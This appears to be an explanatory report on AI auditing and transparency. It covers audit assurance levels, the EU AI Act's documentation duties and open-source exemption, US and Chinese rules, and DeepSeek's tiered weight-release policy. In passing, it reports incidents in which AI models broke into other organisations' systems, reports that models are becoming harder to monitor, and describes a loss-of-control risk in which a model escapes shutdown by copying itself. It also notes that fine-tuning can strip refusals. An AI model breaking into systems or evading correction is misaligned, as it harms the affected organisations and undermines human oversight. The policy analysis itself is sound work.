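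In their January 2026 proposal for AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues defined four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust:

| Level | What the auditor needs | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, much of it supplied by the company, mainly about one system | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum for advanced AI |
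| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Enough access to test assumptions that auditors accept at lower levels, across the company's systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

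Depending on the level and subject of the audit, auditors might have access to the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. The company could show its most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material too sensitive to share directly.

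METR's position at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2, because it covers the company's practices as well as its models. Transluce's pilot is probably closer to AAL-1, because it covers only one kind of test. Neither arrangement could rule out determined deception.

Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

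### Publishing evidence that others can check

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to focus on verifying companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the evidence itself. Other companies could then try the same safety measures, and scientists could challenge the conclusions. Readers could also tell a rigorous evaluator from a lenient one, which they can't do from a verdict alone.

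Even evaluators who favour this approach don't publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach had an appendix on its methods but left out the prompts and code. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of METR's work at Anthropic that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

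A developer can keep its weights and test files private but publish a checksum of them, which lets an auditor confirm later that the files haven't changed. The checksum doesn't show whether the test was good or whether the developer left out worse results.

### Private inspection compared with public weights

| | Research access | Auditors inside the company | Published results | Public weights |
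|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | Whatever the interface allows | Can include unreleased models, staff and internal records | Only the evidence the developer publishes | Complete for the released model, but not for earlier versions |
| Number of independent inspectors | Few | A few small teams | Anyone, within the limits of the evidence | Anyone with the hardware and skill |
| Repeatability | Possible while the developer keeps the same version available | Poor for outsiders, who can't see the private evidence | Good if the developer includes the data and code | Good, because a downloaded copy doesn't change |
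| Independence | The developer grants access and can withdraw it | The developer usually chooses the auditor and can require or request redactions | The developer chooses what to report | Inspectors need no permission |
| Sight of training records | Usually none | Yes, within the agreed scope | Only those the developer publishes | None, unless the developer publishes them separately |
| Irreversible risk | Low | Low, though confidential information could leak | Usually low | High, because nobody can recall the weights |

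The dispute over Solar shows the value of both kinds of inspection. Anyone could test the accusation against Upstage on the published weights, whereas few outsiders could show that METR had misjudged the pace of research at Anthropic, if it had. But the weights didn't settle whether Upstage had trained Solar from scratch. An auditor inside the company could have investigated that by examining the training records and questioning the engineers.

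A developer that publishes weights could also let auditors examine its training records, which would cover much of the information missing from a download. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter likewise want companies to expand public transparency and access for independent researchers alongside embedded evaluation.

The advantage of private inspection is clearest before release, when governments may also test a model. If auditors find a dangerous ability then, the developer can still keep the weights private, whereas outsiders who find it after publication can only warn people.

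## Which technical details does the law require, and who gets to see them?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to give auditors access and negotiated the terms. The EU's AI Act obliges developers to record certain facts about their models and hand some of them over. Its rules for general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks) apply to any company that places one on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. The Act calls that company the provider. Offering a model for download and selling access through an API both count as placing it on the market.

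The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official online text with the amendments of July 2026, sets out four main duties. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation up to date and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
- give a shorter set of information to downstream businesses, which build the model into their own products
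- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training

Only the summary has to be public. Officials must keep whatever else they receive confidential, including trade secrets.

### What each reader gets

Two annexes set the minimum contents of the documents. The table combines the list for regulators, from artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Annex XI*, with the list for downstream businesses, from the European Commission's *Annex XII*.

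| Information | Regulator | Downstream business | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, use policy, release date, licence | Yes | Yes | No duty |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes | No duty |
| Format of inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes, with their maximum size | No duty |
| Tools and instructions for building the model into a product | Yes | Yes, with relevant software versions | No duty |
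| Training methods, key design choices and the reasons for them | Yes | No | No duty |
| Training data | Type, origin, filtering, quantity, how the provider obtained it, and checks for bias | Type, origin and filtering | A summary |
| Computing power, training time and energy use | Yes | No | No duty |
| Detailed test methods and results, adversarial testing, system architecture | Systemic-risk models only | No | No duty |

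The EU puts extra duties on providers of some general-purpose models, called systemic-risk models, because of the models' capabilities or reach. Article 53 requires every provider to include test results in its technical documentation, but only providers of systemic-risk models must describe their testing in the detail that Annex XI lists.

The law divides the details according to what each reader is supposed to do with them. A company that builds a medical chatbot needs to know the model's limits and how long a document it can read, whereas a regulator investigating a fault may need to know why the developer trained the model in a certain way. But the list for downstream companies would not have been enough for Peng and Jagadeesan Nair's audit of power-grid models. The list covers formats and software versions, but not the input code where they found the indexing bug or a checksum to confirm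 which version they had.

Neither annex requires the provider to hand over the training data, the training code or intermediate checkpoints. The regulator gets a description of how the provider made the model, and would need other powers to check whether that description is accurate.

### The Model Documentation Form

In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published a Code of Practice. Providers can sign it voluntarily and, until a formal European standard exists, use it to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter contains the Model Documentation Form, a template that combines the items for regulators and downstream businesses. Its safety and security chapter covers the extra documentation for systemic-risk models.

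Boxes on each line of the form show whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream businesses, so a provider can fill in one document and extract the right version for each reader. Signatories complete the form when they put a model on the market, update it when the facts change, and keep old versions for ten years. Providers must give downstream businesses their part unprompted, and signatories normally have 14 days to answer if a business asks for more. National authorities and the AI Office get theirs only after the AI Office makes a formal request explaining why it needs the information.

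The form also has a line for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a checksum if the provider distributes the files. A regulator could use the checksum to confirm that a downloaded model is the one the provider documented. It would have helped little in the dispute over Upstage's Solar, because a checksum identifies the finished file but doesn't show whether the model was derived from another.

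The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing parts of the form but doesn't require it. A provider that doesn't sign can document its model another way and argue to the Commission that this is adequate.

### The public summary of training content

The provider must use the AI Office's template for the public summary. According to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, an announcement copied on the website of Malta's data protection regulator (IDPC), the summary should give an overview of the training data and list the main collections. The template has separate fields for public datasets, licensed data, pages the provider collected from the web, user data and text generated by other AI models. It also covers the names of the provider's web crawlers, the most heavily used websites, and the steps taken to respect copyright and remove illegal material.

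A newspaper can use a summary like this to find out whether a developer's crawler visited its site, and an auditor can use it as a list of sources when testing what the model has memorized. The summary doesn't show whether a particular article was kept after filtering.

In practice, many summaries are too vague to help even the newspaper. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin looked for summaries as enforcement began in August and graded 38 of the 39 it found (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Most got a C for transparency and between C and D for usefulness. No provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template calls for them. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl without saying which edition they had used, so nobody could look up which pages were in it.

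Some documents also covered too many models. Google published a single summary for whole families of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published one per model, and these often showed differences between models in the same family. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently none for GPT-5.6 Sol. AIAL acknowledges that OpenAI may not be required to publish one for Sol if Luna is its base model.

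The grades are based on the lab's own interpretation of the law. Some of the 20 summaries it lists as missing may exist, since its researchers found several others by accident on obscure pages. Even if they do exist, summaries that specialists can't find are of little use to the public.

### The open source exemption, clause by clause

Article 53(2) exempts some providers from the first two duties, the documentation for regulators and the information for downstream businesses. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a "free and open-source" licence that allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it. DeepSeek's MIT licence for R1 permits all four. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 almost certainly fails because it requires a separate agreement above 700 million users. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*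 (2025) treat usage limits triggered by the number of users as disqualifying.

Other licences are harder to classify. Upstage released Solar Open 2, the successor to the model in the January dispute, under its own licence. According to the model card, *Solar Open 2*, anyone who uses the model to build another must start the new model's name with "Solar" and display "Built with Solar". The Commission accepts a requirement to credit the developer, but a naming requirement goes somewhat further, and no one has tested whether a free licence can include one.

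The provider must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and how to use it. The provider does not have to publish training code or a full account of the data, both of which the Open Source AI Definition requires. The EU's test is therefore weaker than that definition, and an open-weight release under a permissive licence can pass it.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the provider must not monetise the model. Article 53(2) doesn't mention money, but the Commission takes the condition from the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, and applies it through its guidelines. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the exemption means. This uncertainty matters to companies like Moonshot that give away a model's weights and also sell access to it.

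A provider that meets all the conditions must still adopt a copyright policy, publish the training summary and cooperate with the authorities. If it is based outside the EU, it also does not have to appoint a representative there.

The provider of a systemic-risk model has all the ordinary duties, however open the release is. It must also test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act's reasoning, in recital 104, is that openness alone is no reason to excuse such a provider. This is sensible, because publishing a model's architecture doesn't make the model less dangerous.

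People who modify a published model have few duties. The Commission regards them as providers only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, and even then they only have to document their changes. Most fine-tuning uses far less computing power than that, so someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model will rarely have to document anything under these rules.

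### How much training makes a model a systemic risk?

The Act presumes that a model is in the systemic-risk group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. Developers can estimate the total with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per weight to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations in all. Many recent models use only some of their weights for any one token, and these are the active parameters. Solar Open 2 has 250 billion weights, of which 15 billion are active, and Upstage trained it on about 12 trillion tokens:

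6 × (15 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴

This is about a ninth of the threshold. Upstage would have needed about 111 trillion tokens to reach it with the same design. Someone who mistakenly counted all 250 billion weights would get 1.8 × 10²⁵ and conclude that the model was over the threshold.

The rule covers only the main calculations of one training run. It leaves out the extra computation needed to relate distant parts of a long text to each other and to generate training text with another model. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model may write many trial answers for each one it learns from. The Act counts cumulative computing power, so some of this omitted computation can matter.

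Upstage started Solar Open 2 with weights from its earlier model, but kept only 2.3% of them because the design changed. Counting the compute used to train the earlier model would probably not bring the total to 10²⁵ floating-point operations. That model has 12 billion active parameters, so it would have had to be trained on about 124 trillion tokens for the combined total to reach that level.

Hardware use is another way to check the total. Upstage reports two million hours on Nvidia B200 chips, each of which can do at most about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. At full speed throughout, the chips would have done 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. To pass the threshold, they would have had to average 62% of full speed, which is more than developers usually manage. The estimate from the rule implies only about 7%. Either the training was inefficient or the two million hours include a lot of work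 that the rule omits, so the true total may be closer to the threshold than the rule's estimate.

An outsider can count the active parameters in a published model but has to rely on the provider for the number of training tokens. For a closed model, both figures usually come from the provider.

Computing power is also only a rough guide to ability. By the same rule, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, while DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴. But DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on most of the tests for which DeepSeek published results. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A provider whose model is above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model shouldn't be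 classified this way.

The Commission uses a lower figure, 10²³ operations, as a rough test of whether a model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose. Gensyn, which published a hash for every training step of OPEN-1B, used about 3.8 × 10²¹ operations to train it, so Gensyn probably has no duties under these rules. Training the 32-billion-weight version of OLMo on one pass through its 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²³ operations, so the exemption matters for that model.

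### Can published weights replace the documents?

The Commission justifies the exemption partly by saying that open source models provide transparency "through their open nature". Readers can test this claim against the contents of Annex XI.

| What the regulator would otherwise receive | Can it find this in an open-weight release? |
|---|---|
| Architecture, number of parameters, formats, licence | Yes, in the published files |
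| Intended tasks and use policy | Usually, in the model card |
| Training methods and reasons for design choices | Only if the developer describes them |
| Origin and filtering of the training data | No, although tests can reveal some memorised texts |
| Computing power and training time | Only if the developer states them |
| Energy use | Only if the developer states it or gives enough detail for an estimate |

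Weights are a good substitute for facts about the finished model. They are more useful than a description because the regulator can run tests that the provider didn't think of. However, the regulator can't learn much from them about how the model was trained.

Developers sometimes publish technical details they don't have to. Upstage published its GPU-hours, for example, so anyone can estimate that the chips used roughly two gigawatt-hours of electricity, at about one kilowatt each. But Islam and Zaman found that most developers of open-weight models disclose little about training.

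Recital 104 of the Act acknowledges that an open source release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data, which is why the summary and the copyright policy remain compulsory. But the summary doesn't cover the training method, the reasons behind it, or the energy used. An exempt provider can keep these details to itself, and it doesn't have to maintain a document of them even for the regulator to request.

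Several leading open-weight developers fall short on the compulsory summary. AIAL found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek or Alibaba. By contrast, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that Hugging Face had already published a detailed summary when leading commercial firms had not.

The exemption still has a reasonable purpose. A university that publishes a model for research may have nobody to write regulatory paperwork, and it may already disclose more than the annexes require. But a company can also qualify by publishing only the weights and basic instructions. The exemption would fit the Commission's reasoning better if it also required developers to publish their training methods and the computing power they used.

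### Powers since 2 August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Models already on the market by that date, such as DeepSeek-R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission writes in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that its first choice is private "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. If these fail, the Commission can formally demand information, evaluate the model itself, require the provider to reduce a risk, or have the model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's news service.

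Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials evaluating a model can demand access to its weights, its source code and the machines that run it. They can inspect and change the model's internal state as it runs, and can ask for any access that the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal which tests the officials ran.

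Outside experts may do this work for the Commission. Before appointing them, officials must consider any contracts the experts have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert, but the Commission decides. This addresses two weaknesses of METR's and Transluce's arrangements, in which the company picks the auditor and limits access. The public benefits less, because officials and experts must also protect business secrets.

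The Commission can download an open-weight model's weights like anyone else. Its legal powers matter more for access to records of how the weights were produced, versions the developer never released, and the service that customers use.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. This power could stop a planned release of weights but not reverse an earlier one.

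### The first requests for information

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the contents two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen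 said these included developers that had not published the training summary or had ignored informal questions.

A company that doesn't answer can receive a second request and risks a fine if it ignores that one. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report, describes the letters as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

The Commission has not named the recipients, but it seems likely that they included open-weight developers. A spokesman said the recipients were in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). About two weeks earlier, AIAL had failed to find summaries from most of the big Chinese developers, and developers must publish a summary even if they qualify for the open source exemption.

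The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

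*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the model with the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach was one OpenAI used only internally, as *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out. The Commission's guidelines cover an internal model if the company needs it to provide a product or service to others, or if its use affects people's rights in the EU. A research model might not meet either condition, in which case the developer may not owe any documents on it.

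In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups note that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, including their computing power and test results. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. The Commission now has the legal power to verify them, but the August letters were requests for the companies' own answers.

### California, New York and Illinois

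American states have focused on how developers manage catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they test for dangerous abilities, when they would act on the results, and how they protect unreleased weights.

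The company must also publish a report with each new frontier model. The report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, and summarises the company's risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. The law doesn't require the report to state the architecture, the number of parameters or the computing power. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets, and is the closest American equivalent to the EU's public summary.

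The public learns less about incidents, because incident reports are exempt from public records requests and the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers can also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

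New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require companies with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Companies can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits are important because readers can't tell from a published safety framework whether the company followed it.

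None of the three laws requires developers to publish weights, and none has an exemption like the EU's open source exemption, which requires publishing them. The laws also don't cover most developers of smaller open models. For example, Solar Open 2 was trained with about one-ninetieth of the computing power set as California's threshold.

### Disclosure to regulators in China

In China, generative AI providers owe their main disclosure duties to the authorities. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers of services that could influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. During an inspection, a provider must explain where its training data came from, how much there was, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works.

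This overlaps with the EU's list for regulators, but the Measures don't require a public summary of the training data. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a developer's duties depend on the service it runs there, not just on whether it publishes weights. A Chinese regulator may therefore know things about the training data of a model like Qwen or DeepSeek that foreign companies downloading the model can't find out.

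## How do developers decide whether to publish weights?

The laws described so far mostly let developers choose whether to publish weights, although the European Commission can keep a model off the EU market. A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they are published. The Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai call this asymmetry a defining feature of the problem in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026.

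### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer that runs its model as a service can watch for misuse, close an account and fix a fault for every customer at once. It can't do any of this for downloaded copies. It doesn't know who is running them, and it usually can't trace harmful use back to anyone.

Publishing weights also weakens safeguards, because the service's filters don't come with the download and users can fine-tune away the refusals trained into the weights. Concordia AI and Z.ai cite research in which models modified this way could assist with dangerous tasks. Once one person has removed the refusals, they can share the modified copy with everyone else.

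Companies can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it for their own business. Researchers have found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. When many companies build on the same few models, a fault in one affects every product built on it. The original developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

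Labels for AI-generated content have the same weakness. A service can add a watermark, a hidden marker, to everything its model produces, but someone running the model at home can leave the watermark out, which makes fake material harder for platforms and fact-checkers to recognise.

### Comparing the risk with what people already have

All this makes publishing a model riskier than offering the same model online. It doesn't tell us how much danger a particular release adds. Supporters of open release argue that the developer should look at the difference:

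added risk = risk if the developer publishes the model − risk if it doesn't

If people can already download a model that is just as good at attacking computer systems, publishing a new model's weights adds little to the risk of such attacks. The developer also has to consider the benefits of publishing. Security teams can adapt an open-weight model and run it on their own machines when they investigate an attack. Organisations with sensitive data can keep it on their premises, and speakers of less common languages can train the model to serve them better. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that such benefits may outweigh the added risk.

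This comparison is a sound way to think about a release, but it is easy to get wrong if it considers only what the models can do and not how many people can run them. Few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3. Many more could run a model that was slightly worse at cyberattacks but fitted on a single graphics chip, so it might add more risk than its test scores suggest.

### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December

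DeepSeek has built this comparison into a release policy. On the evening of 3 December 2026, it posted a 12-page summary of the policy in the transparency section of its website. The summary was gone by the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) based on copies that readers had saved. The article gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy or may just be revising it, so the rules may not be in force.

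When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, the model's system card did not mention any pre-release safety testing, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. DeepSeek might have run tests without reporting them.

Under its new policy, DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that a model DeepSeek clears for its own website and API doesn't automatically qualify for download. The policy opens by reaffirming the company's commitment to open weights, and DeepSeek doesn't regard openness as a risk in itself, though some developers took the policy as a sign that it would stop publishing weights.

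DeepSeek assesses each model in four risk areas:

- **Cyberattacks:** whether the model could carry out attacks on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological risks:** whether it makes such weapons easier to develop, obtain or use.
- **Harmful manipulation:** whether it could persuade or deceive large numbers of people, or people who make important decisions.
- **Loss of control:** whether it might pursue goals its developers didn't intend and escape correction or shutdown, for example by copying or improving itself.

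*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the fullest account of the policy, says that DeepSeek asks three questions in each area: what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available on that channel reduce the risk enough. The first two questions distinguish a model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so from one that deceives them readily.

A downloaded model differs most from an online service in its safeguards. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek tests every model it intends to publish with its online service's filters turned off. This is the right test because anyone who downloads the model will have it without those filters.

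### Three tiers

DeepSeek then compares the model with open-weight models and with the leading closed models available through an API. The comparison determines which of three tiers the model falls into for each risk area.

| Tier | The model's ability in that area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
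| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without filters and approval from the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and approval from the ethics committee |

A red line is an outcome that a developer considers too harmful to accept. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Other Chinese developers can use the framework too.

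At L2, DeepSeek must apply its safeguards strictly and prioritize those that still work after release. It must also consider publishing in phases. At L3, the weights stay private unless the analysis justifies an exception.

An invented model, Heron, illustrates how the tiers work. This example assumes DeepSeek can score every ability from 0 to 100, though its real method is more complex.

| Risk area | Heron | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Heron's tier |
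|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 72 | 65 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 41 | 50 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 60 | 74 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 52 | 58 | 76 | L1 |

Heron's average is 55, below the strongest open-weight model's 58, so a policy based on averages would put it in L1. DeepSeek grades each area separately to catch models like Heron, which are unremarkable overall but unusually strong in one dangerous area.

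DeepSeek could offer Heron online as soon as the model passed the assessment for that channel. To publish the weights, DeepSeek would have to meet the L2 conditions, even though Heron is in L1 for three of the four areas. The same network holds all of a model's abilities, so DeepSeek can't publish Heron's biology abilities without also publishing its hacking abilities.

The red-line analysis would assess whether attackers could use Heron without filters to cause an unacceptable outcome. A filter on DeepSeek's servers would not reduce that risk, but removing attack-related material from the training data might, because that changes what the model learns. The ethics committee would then approve or refuse the release.

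If the committee found the remaining risk too high, DeepSeek could pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Removing the ability might make Heron less useful to people defending against attacks.

### The bar for L1 keeps rising

Other companies' releases affect a model's tier. If a rival publishes an open-weight model that scores 75 for cyberattacks while DeepSeek is still considering Heron, Heron drops to L1 and DeepSeek can publish it without a red-line analysis. Every stronger open release raises the cutoff for L1. The cutoff shouldn't fall again, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are published.

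The upper boundary moves as well. If Heron had scored 81 for cyberattacks, it would have been in L3, but a new closed model scoring 85 would then have moved it down to L2. So DeepSeek could get a model into a lower tier just by waiting for a higher-scoring closed model.

This follows from the argument about added risk, and it makes some sense, because publishing Heron probably adds little risk if a stronger model is already available to everyone. But it also lets the least cautious developer set the L1 bar for all the others. A rival with no release policy can raise the bar at any time by publishing a stronger model, while DeepSeek's own L1 releases can't raise it because they are by definition weaker than the strongest open-weight model.

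Small increases in risk can also accumulate across releases. Suppose developers publish a series of L2 models, each scoring two points higher for cyberattacks than the one before. Starting from 65, the seventh release reaches 79, just below the leading closed model in the example. A committee that looked at one release at a time might approve all seven because each added only two points. According to 程, DeepSeek records both a release's marginal contribution to risk, which is the amount it adds by itself, and its cumulative contribution. That could prevent the problem if the committee is willing to refuse a release because of the cumulative figure.

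DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis only from L2 upwards, which leaves a further gap at L1. Red lines stay the same when a competitor releases a model. If the strongest open-weight model had already crossed one, a slightly weaker new model would still count as L1, and DeepSeek could publish it after the ordinary assessment. DeepSeek could close this gap by doing a shorter red-line analysis for every model it publishes.

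For now, L3 may rarely apply. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones by months, so they would be rated L2 at most. But the lag could differ in the other three areas, and an L3 rating in any one area triggers the strictest rule.

The comparison with closed models has its own bias. DeepSeek tests its own model without filters, but it can probably test a competitor's closed model only through an API. If that model refuses dangerous questions, its score will be too low. DeepSeek's model might then reach L3 sooner than it should, an error on the side of caution.

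### What DeepSeek will publish, and what it won't

For each hazard, DeepSeek estimates how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how uncertain the estimate is. Its red-line analysis covers where people would use the model, who might cause harm with it and what abilities it would give them. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full safety-margin analyses for the most capable models.

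An L3 model needs a "documented" safety margin, but the document is internal, so outsiders can't tell how wide the margin is or what DeepSeek would have considered too narrow. Expert judgement may be reasonable here, because a single test score is a poor measure of danger. But DeepSeek could publish the analysis afterwards, leaving out any details that would help an attacker.

The public will get a model card with every general-purpose model, and a technical report in some cases. Between them, these documents should cover:

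- the version, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence
- the intended uses and known limits
- the data used for pre-training and later training, and how DeepSeek handled personal information in it
- a statement that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, with the risk areas covered, a summary of the test results, the main conclusions and the reasons for the release decision

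The statement is the most useful addition because it would give outsiders specific claims to check, including the results of any outside tests. The promise to describe the data is also welcome, since DeepSeek's models met fewer and fewer of the disclosure requirements that Islam and Zaman applied. But the description could be a single vague paragraph, as many of the EU's training summaries show.

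DeepSeek also plans to cover the four kinds of harm in its licence and terms of use. It has released most of its weights under the permissive MIT licence, so it would have to add separate terms or change the licence. Neither would stop a determined attacker who runs the model privately. After release, DeepSeek will follow news and research about its models and accept reports of problems from the public. It can learn about misuse this way, but it can't switch off the copy being misused.

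### Who makes the decision

DeepSeek's AI science and technology ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. They come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee oversees the policy, considers major changes to it and receives reports on risk assessments and serious incidents. It can invite outside experts when it thinks it needs them.

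According to ChinaTechNews, the teams that run the safety tests must be independent of the teams that manage releases. That should make it harder for a product manager to influence a test result. But a committee of employees still makes the final decision, and some of them come from the teams that build and sell the model. 刘 doubts whether companies will follow their own safety rules when those rules conflict with their commercial interests.

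Giving an outside member a vote on the committee would help, as would requiring the committee to publish its reasons when it overrides the safety team. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of one of its models from Concordia AI, which published the results on 25 November. Such an assessment can inform the committee, but it doesn't give the assessor a say in the release decision.

### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai

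The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is guidance that any developer can adopt. It applies only to open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of the most advanced models, so that smaller releases don't face needless obstacles.

Concordia AI and Z.ai started from the same Shanghai framework as DeepSeek. Much of that framework depends on the developer being able to restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a model. Concordia AI and Z.ai identified the steps that require this control and adapted them for models that anyone can download.

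Their approach uses two kinds of threshold. Yellow lines are early warnings that call for stronger safety measures, and red lines mark unacceptable outcomes. A model can therefore be in a green, yellow or red zone.

| | DeepSeek's policy | Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | The abilities of other companies' models, then red lines | Yellow and red lines |
| Factors in the analysis | Where people use the model, who might cause harm, and what the model enables | The same three, plus how well society could withstand the harm |
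| Loss of control | One of the four risk areas | Left out of the risks that open release increases |
| Who it applies to | DeepSeek | Any developer of advanced open-weight models that adopts it |

Fixed thresholds don't rise when a competitor releases a model, but they are harder to apply. A developer can compare two models' test scores in a few days, but it can't directly observe whether a model would contribute to a catastrophe. DeepSeek's tiers are a practical way to decide which models need this harder analysis, as long as the analysis doesn't also become more lenient whenever competitors move ahead.

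Concordia AI and Z.ai also argue that the warning thresholds should be lower for models that anyone can download. A closed model's filters and account checks reduce the risk, so the same ability is more likely to cause harm in a published model. Because they also consider society's resilience, an ability that is too dangerous to publish today might be acceptable once the organisations at risk have fixed the weaknesses it exploits. A developer therefore has a better reason to wait for those fixes than to wait for a competitor's release.

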